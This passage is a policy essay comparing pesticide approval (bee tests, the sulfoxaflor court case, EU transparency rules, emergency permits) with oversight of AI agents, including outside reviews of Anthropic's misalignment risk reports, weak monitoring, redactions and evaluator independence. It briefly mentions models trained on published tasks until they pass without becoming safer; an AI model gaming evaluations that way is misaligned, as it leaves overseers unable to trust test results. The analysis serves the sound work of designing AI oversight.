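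AI agents change every few months, so it would make more sense to require a new assessment when something relevant changes, such as the model, its permissions or the number of runs, than to set a fixed expiry date like the EU's. The number of runs matters even if the software stays the same, for the reason Milner and Boyd gave about pesticides. A developer could let an agent do 100,000 runs a day, search the logs and outside complaints for harm, and raise the limit tenfold only if the results were acceptable. Some harm would still go undiscovered at each step, but fewer people would be exposed to it before anyone had looked.

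## Who runs the tests, who sees the data and who decides

Raising an agent's daily limit in steps works only if a competent judge with no stake in the outcome reviews each step. For pesticides, the company supplies the tests and an authority judges them. AI developers mostly do both jobs themselves, although in 2026 some gave outsiders more access to check their work.

### Why the seller pays

The company can hire a laboratory to run the tests or use its own. The authority's scientists review the studies and may ask for more, but they rarely run experiments themselves. This arrangement exists mainly because testing a new active ingredient costs millions of dollars, and it seems fair that the company that will profit should pay. Paying also gives the company a reason to drop a chemical early if the first results look bad.

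Two sets of rules limit what the company can do with this control. Test guidelines, many of them from the OECD, fix the species, the duration and the endpoints so that regulators can compare products. Good Laboratory Practice sets record-keeping rules that let inspectors reconstruct a study afterwards. US authorities introduced these rules after inspectors in the 1970s found fabricated results at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, then one of the country's largest toxicology laboratories. A jury convicted three of its former officials in 1983. OECD countries generally accept one another's studies if they follow both sets of rules, so a company doesn't have to repeat the same test on new animals in each country.

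A study can have good records and still be uninformative. A laboratory could have followed every rule and still missed the imidacloprid in French sunflowers because its method was not sensitive enough.

The guidelines also change slowly. In 2021, the OECD published a method for testing whether bees find their way home, nine years after the French experiment with radio-tagged bees. Use of the method is optional.

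### Studies that outsiders or regulators did not see

For decades, people outside the companies and the authorities could seldom read the full studies. In 2016 Greenpeace used a freedom of information request to obtain unpublished field studies by Bayer and Syngenta from EPA. High concentrations of clothianidin and thiamethoxam had seriously harmed honey bee colonies, but the companies had found no significant harm below 40 parts per billion for clothianidin and 50 for thiamethoxam, levels higher than bees usually encounter in a crop. The studies were fairly reassuring about normal use, but independent scientists had spent years arguing about field evidence without being able to check them.

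Keeping a study from the regulator is worse. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides in the European Union* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) covers 35 studies that companies had submitted to EPA on whether pesticides harm the developing brains of young rats. Nine of them (26%) were missing from the EU files. Mie and Rudén judged that seven of the nine had an actual or potential effect on the EU's assessment. Companies replied that they had met the EU's data requirements at the time. These studies concern human health, so they don't show how often companies withhold studies on bees or fish. The method also can't find a study that a company gave to neither authority.

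EU law now makes both kinds of secrecy harder. More than a million people had signed a petition to ban the weedkiller glyphosate and change how the EU assesses pesticides. In 2019 the EU's General Court ruled that EFSA had wrongly refused access to parts of the glyphosate studies. For applications submitted since March 2021, a new transparency law requires EFSA to publish the supporting studies near the start of an assessment. A company can keep a detail secret only if it falls into one of a few categories, such as the manufacturing process, and its release could cause significant harm. Companies and laboratories must also notify EFSA of a study before it begins. If a company later leaves a notified study out of its application without a good reason, the application is invalid, and resubmitting it with the study delays the company by six months.

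The notification rule matters most for detecting selective submission, because publishing an application can't show what the company left out. But the law doesn't automatically make the older files public, and they cover most of the pesticides now in use.

The United States handles commercial secrets differently. After EPA registers a pesticide, members of the public can request the safety studies, but they must first declare that they won't pass the studies to a multinational pesticide company. This lets critics check the evidence while keeping it from competitors.

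### How EPA approved sulfoxaflor without the studies it had requested

A regulator may approve a product even when it has the studies and sees their faults. Judge Mary Schroeder's opinion in *Pollinator Stewardship Council v. U.S.E.P.A* (2015) recounts how this happened with sulfoxaflor, one of the successors to the neonicotinoids.

Dow applied in 2010 to sell the insecticide sulfoxaflor for use at up to 0.133 pounds per acre. In the first tier of the risk assessment, EPA estimated that a bee could swallow 4.3 micrograms. The LD50, the dose that kills half the bees tested, is 0.052 micrograms. Dividing the first number by the second gives a risk quotient of 83, and EPA's level of concern is 0.4. Using residues measured in pollen and nectar lowered the quotient to 5.7 or less, depending on the type of bee, but it was still above the level of concern, and EPA suspected that the residue studies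 understated the risk.

The answer therefore depended on the second tier of tests. Dow submitted six studies of colonies in tunnels over treated crops. Five used only 0.006 to 0.088 pounds per acre. The sixth reached the full rate in two of its seven applications, but it was designed to measure residues in plants and had no controls for judging harm to bees. The rate matters because, under the typical relation between dose and death described earlier, a pesticide that killed half the bees at the full rate would kill 17% at half that rate and almost none at a twentieth of it.

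In the two studies that gave the best information on brood, the colony's developing young, 56% and 65% of the brood in the untreated tunnels died, so nobody could tell whether sulfoxaflor had killed any in the treated ones. EPA concluded that adult bees recovered within three days at the low rates, and that the effects on brood and on long-term colony health at the full rate were "inconclusive".

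In January 2013 EPA proposed a conditional registration, which lets a company sell a product while it produces missing data. The maximum rate would fall to 0.09 pounds per acre, and Dow would have to do a better tunnel study and another residue study. In May EPA instead granted an unconditional registration at the lower rate, although Dow had not completed the studies. It required longer gaps between sprays and limited spraying of some crops around bloom. Crops such as citrus bloom for so long that a ban during bloom wouldn't work, so their labels carried only a suggestion to warn nearby beekeepers and spray when bees were less active.

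When beekeepers sued, EPA and Dow argued that inconclusive studies showed sulfoxaflor did not cause unreasonable harm. "Neither logic nor precedent can sustain this position," Schroeder wrote. Their stronger defence was that the product had nearly passed the first tier of tests, so the faults in the second hardly mattered. At the lower rate, only 2 of 66 nectar measurements and 1 of 66 pollen measurements in the main residue study exceeded the level of concern, which is cautious by design. Schroeder accepted that the threshold might be too cautious but held that EPA had to follow its own rule. A third judge, N. Randy Smith, wrote separately that he was inclined to think EPA had given in to public pressure for the product and then looked for studies to justify the decision, as Courthouse News reports.

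The court cancelled the approval because leaving it in place risked more environmental harm than removing it. It did not find that sulfoxaflor was too dangerous to sell. EPA approved narrower uses in 2016 and wider ones in 2019, after more studies. The same court then found that EPA had failed to meet its duties to endangered species, but this time left the product on sale while the agency corrected the error (Ninth Circuit, 2022).

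The beekeepers could win because EPA had published a threshold and a list of the missing studies, and because the law let them ask a court to check the decision against both. If EPA had kept its assessment private, or had only promised to use good judgement, the judges would have had little to check the decision against.

### How governments stalled the bee guidance

In Europe, the dispute was about whether to adopt a better set of tests at all. The 2013 bee guidance, which member states never endorsed, would have added multi-day feeding tests, tests on larvae, and tests on wild bees.

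Manufacturers objected that most products would fail the first tier, including weedkillers of low toxicity to bees, and that the field studies needed to clear them would be impossibly large. The objection about field studies was reasonable. With the variation between fields assumed earlier, an 80% chance of detecting a 7% loss in colony size requires about 57 treated and 57 untreated fields, twice as many as for a 10% loss. But the size of field studies doesn't affect laboratory tests on larvae, which regulators could have adopted separately.

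In 2019, the Commission proposed a compromise: adopting only the part on short-term toxicity. The European Parliament rejected the proposal by 533 votes to 67 because it left out long-term effects, larvae and wild bees. The Commission then asked EFSA to revise the whole document.

The public could not see which governments had objected, because the officials met in private. The French campaign group Pollinis asked the Commission for documents showing each country's position, but the Commission refused, arguing that disclosure would harm its decision-making. The General Court ruled for Pollinis in 2022, and the EU's highest court dismissed the Commission's appeal in January 2025, more than eleven years after EFSA published the guidance.

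The 2002 guidance applied as long as governments disagreed, so a company whose product passed the old tests but might fail the new ones benefited from every year of delay. A different default would have changed that incentive, such as a rule that new tests take effect after two years unless a majority of governments vote against them.

### Emergency permits for banned seed coatings

EU countries can also issue permits of up to 120 days for products the EU has not approved, if a danger to crops "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means". After the 2018 neonicotinoid ban, several governments used this exception to allow sugar beet seed coated with neonicotinoids. Farmers sow beet once a year, so a 120-day permit covers the whole sowing season, and a government that issues one every spring has largely undone the ban for that crop.

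Aphids spread a virus that cut the French beet harvest by roughly 30% in 2020. In 2021 EFSA reviewed 17 permits from 11 countries and found all of them justified, either because growers had no alternative or because the pest might become resistant to the alternatives. Growers harvest sugar beet before it flowers, so bees don't feed on it, but the bees may visit later crops or weeds that take up residues from the soil.

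PAN Europe, another environmental group and a beekeeper challenged six Belgian emergency permits. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country cannot use the emergency exception to allow seed coatings that the EU has expressly banned. Within days, France dropped the permit it had planned for that year. The ruling doesn't stop emergency permits in general.

Britain, which had left the EU, made an exception for coated beet seed in 2021 that applied only if a forecast put virus infection at 9% or more. The forecast was 8.4%, so growers could not use the coating. A numerical threshold leaves less room for interpretation than the word "emergency", but the government also chose the threshold, and it set a different one in later years.

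### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

An AI developer can release a model without the kind of approval that Syngenta needs from EPA before selling a pesticide to farmers. Developers run most of the safety tests on their own models, decide what the results mean and choose what to publish. Outside reviewers read some of the evidence, on terms the developer agrees to.

Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk give an unusually good view of how outside review works, because METR has published reviews of several of them. The reviews cover the monitoring a developer would need to notice everyday harm to third parties, such as a misdirected email, but not that harm itself.

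In its August 2026 report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing.

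Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but they attributed this mainly to its models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that anyone would have found out if the risk had been higher.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not change the overall verdict, but they weakened one of the reasons for believing it. This matters for later models because limited capability stops protecting people once a more capable model arrives.

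A second comparison between public and private versions supports the same conclusion. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

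Two examples from one company can't show how often developers leave out unwelcome evidence. Anthropic also gave METR the material voluntarily, and a developer that keeps such files private will never face this kind of criticism.

### More access, and the power that is still missing

In October 2026 Anthropic widened METR's access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's, and evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

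Anthropic can still redact non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large product of the new arrangement, the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR is allowed to say that redactions occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that much of the assessment rests on evidence they can't see.

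*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no cash from developers, but it accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money, and Gyges traces part of its other funding to investors in Anthropic. Above all, Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

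The financial criticism would apply even more strongly to pesticide laboratories, which depend on companies' fees, and EPA gets part of its pesticide budget from applicants' fees. But a pesticide company can't choose another regulator if it dislikes EPA's decision, whereas a developer can stop inviting METR. This is a weakness even if METR's findings are all correct, because evaluators whose access depends on a developer's goodwill have a reason to soften what they write. The harsh wording in the October review suggests that METR hasn't softened its writing much so far.

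Voluntary participation can also bias the overall results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which a company could leave without public notice. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

### Registering tests and publishing data

Pesticide law offers several rules that could apply to agent evaluations, some much harder to adopt than others. The easiest is to register a test before running it. Suppose an agent harms a third party once in 1,000 runs on average. A test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of finding no harm. If the developer conducts the test five times and publishes only the cleanest result, it has a 90% chance of reporting no harm. A public register of planned tests would reveal the other four tests.

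The entry could list only the model version, the permissions, the number of runs and what counts as harm. Developers run too many informal tests during training to register them all, so it would make sense to require registration only for tests they intend to cite as evidence of safety. A developer could still practise in private until it was sure of passing, which is much easier with software than with beehives. An outside body could reduce this problem by choosing the final tasks and keeping them secret until the test.

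Publishing data is riskier. Logs of harmful runs may contain private information about the people harmed, or instructions for breaking into a system that its owner hasn't fixed. Anthropic's worry about competitors is also more serious for AI than for pesticides. A description of a training method may be immediately useful to a rival, whereas a rival that reads a bee study still can't sell the pesticide while the patent lasts. One compromise, based on the American rule on pesticide studies, could be to let accredited researchers read the evidence after promising not to work for or advise a competing developer for some time. Some of them might break that promise, and the disclosure couldn't be undone.

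Results from tests of an agent's effects on third parties should be easier to publish than research secrets. A competitor would learn very little about how to train a better model from the number of runs in which an agent contacted a stranger without permission.

### A reviewer who can refuse

Of the pesticide rules that could be copied for AI, a reviewer's power to refuse approval would have the biggest drawbacks. The insecticide isocycloseram took almost four and a half years from application to approval. An AI model that waited that long would be obsolete before anyone could use it, and people would lose whatever benefits it could have brought in the meantime. A government reviewer would also need staff who understand the newest models, and AI companies can usually pay such people more.

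A narrower, less burdensome power would let a reviewer approve a model's release but withhold one permission, such as sending email to people outside the user's organisation, until the developer supplied a missing test. Conditional registration works similarly for pesticides, but EPA gave sulfoxaflor full approval before the missing data arrived. To guard against this, any permission granted before the data arrived could expire on a fixed date unless the developer supplied them, and third parties could have a right to challenge the decision in court.

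Urgent cases would also need an exception, for instance if hospitals needed an agent to repair a security flaw that criminals were already using. Judging by the beet permits, it should be limited to a named task and a measurable danger, and should not be renewed on the same grounds the following year.

A right of refusal does little to protect third parties if the reviewer looks only for catastrophes. To refuse anything over smaller harms, the reviewer would first need a protection goal that covers them.

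### Whether fixed protocols age too fast

Developers can object that any fixed test will be out of date by the time regulators agree on it. The homing test took nine years even though honey bees stayed the same, whereas AI models change every few months. Unlike bee tests, fixed tasks also lose their value once published, because developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, until it passes them without becoming safer in other situations.

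This is a good argument against fixing the tasks, but a weaker one against fixing the procedure. Whichever model is newest, regulators could require a minimum number of runs, complete logs, a careless agent as a control, and a count of every outside person or system affected. An outside body would write new tasks for each round and publish them afterwards. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A fixed procedure would provide some of that repeatability even as the tasks changed.

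Changing the tasks makes results harder to compare from year to year. Evaluators could run the same old agent in every round as a reference, much as bee laboratories use a known poison. If the reference agent causes harm in 10% of runs on last year's tasks and 20% on this year's, the new tasks are about twice as likely to lead to harm, and a new agent that causes harm in 8% of runs this year would have done so in about 4% last year.

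That conversion assumes that harder tasks affect both agents in the same proportion. This could fail, as a single conversion factor between bee species does. Using three or four reference agents from different developers would show how much the conversions differ. The developers would have to keep those old models running for years, which would use computing power but wouldn't delay any releases.
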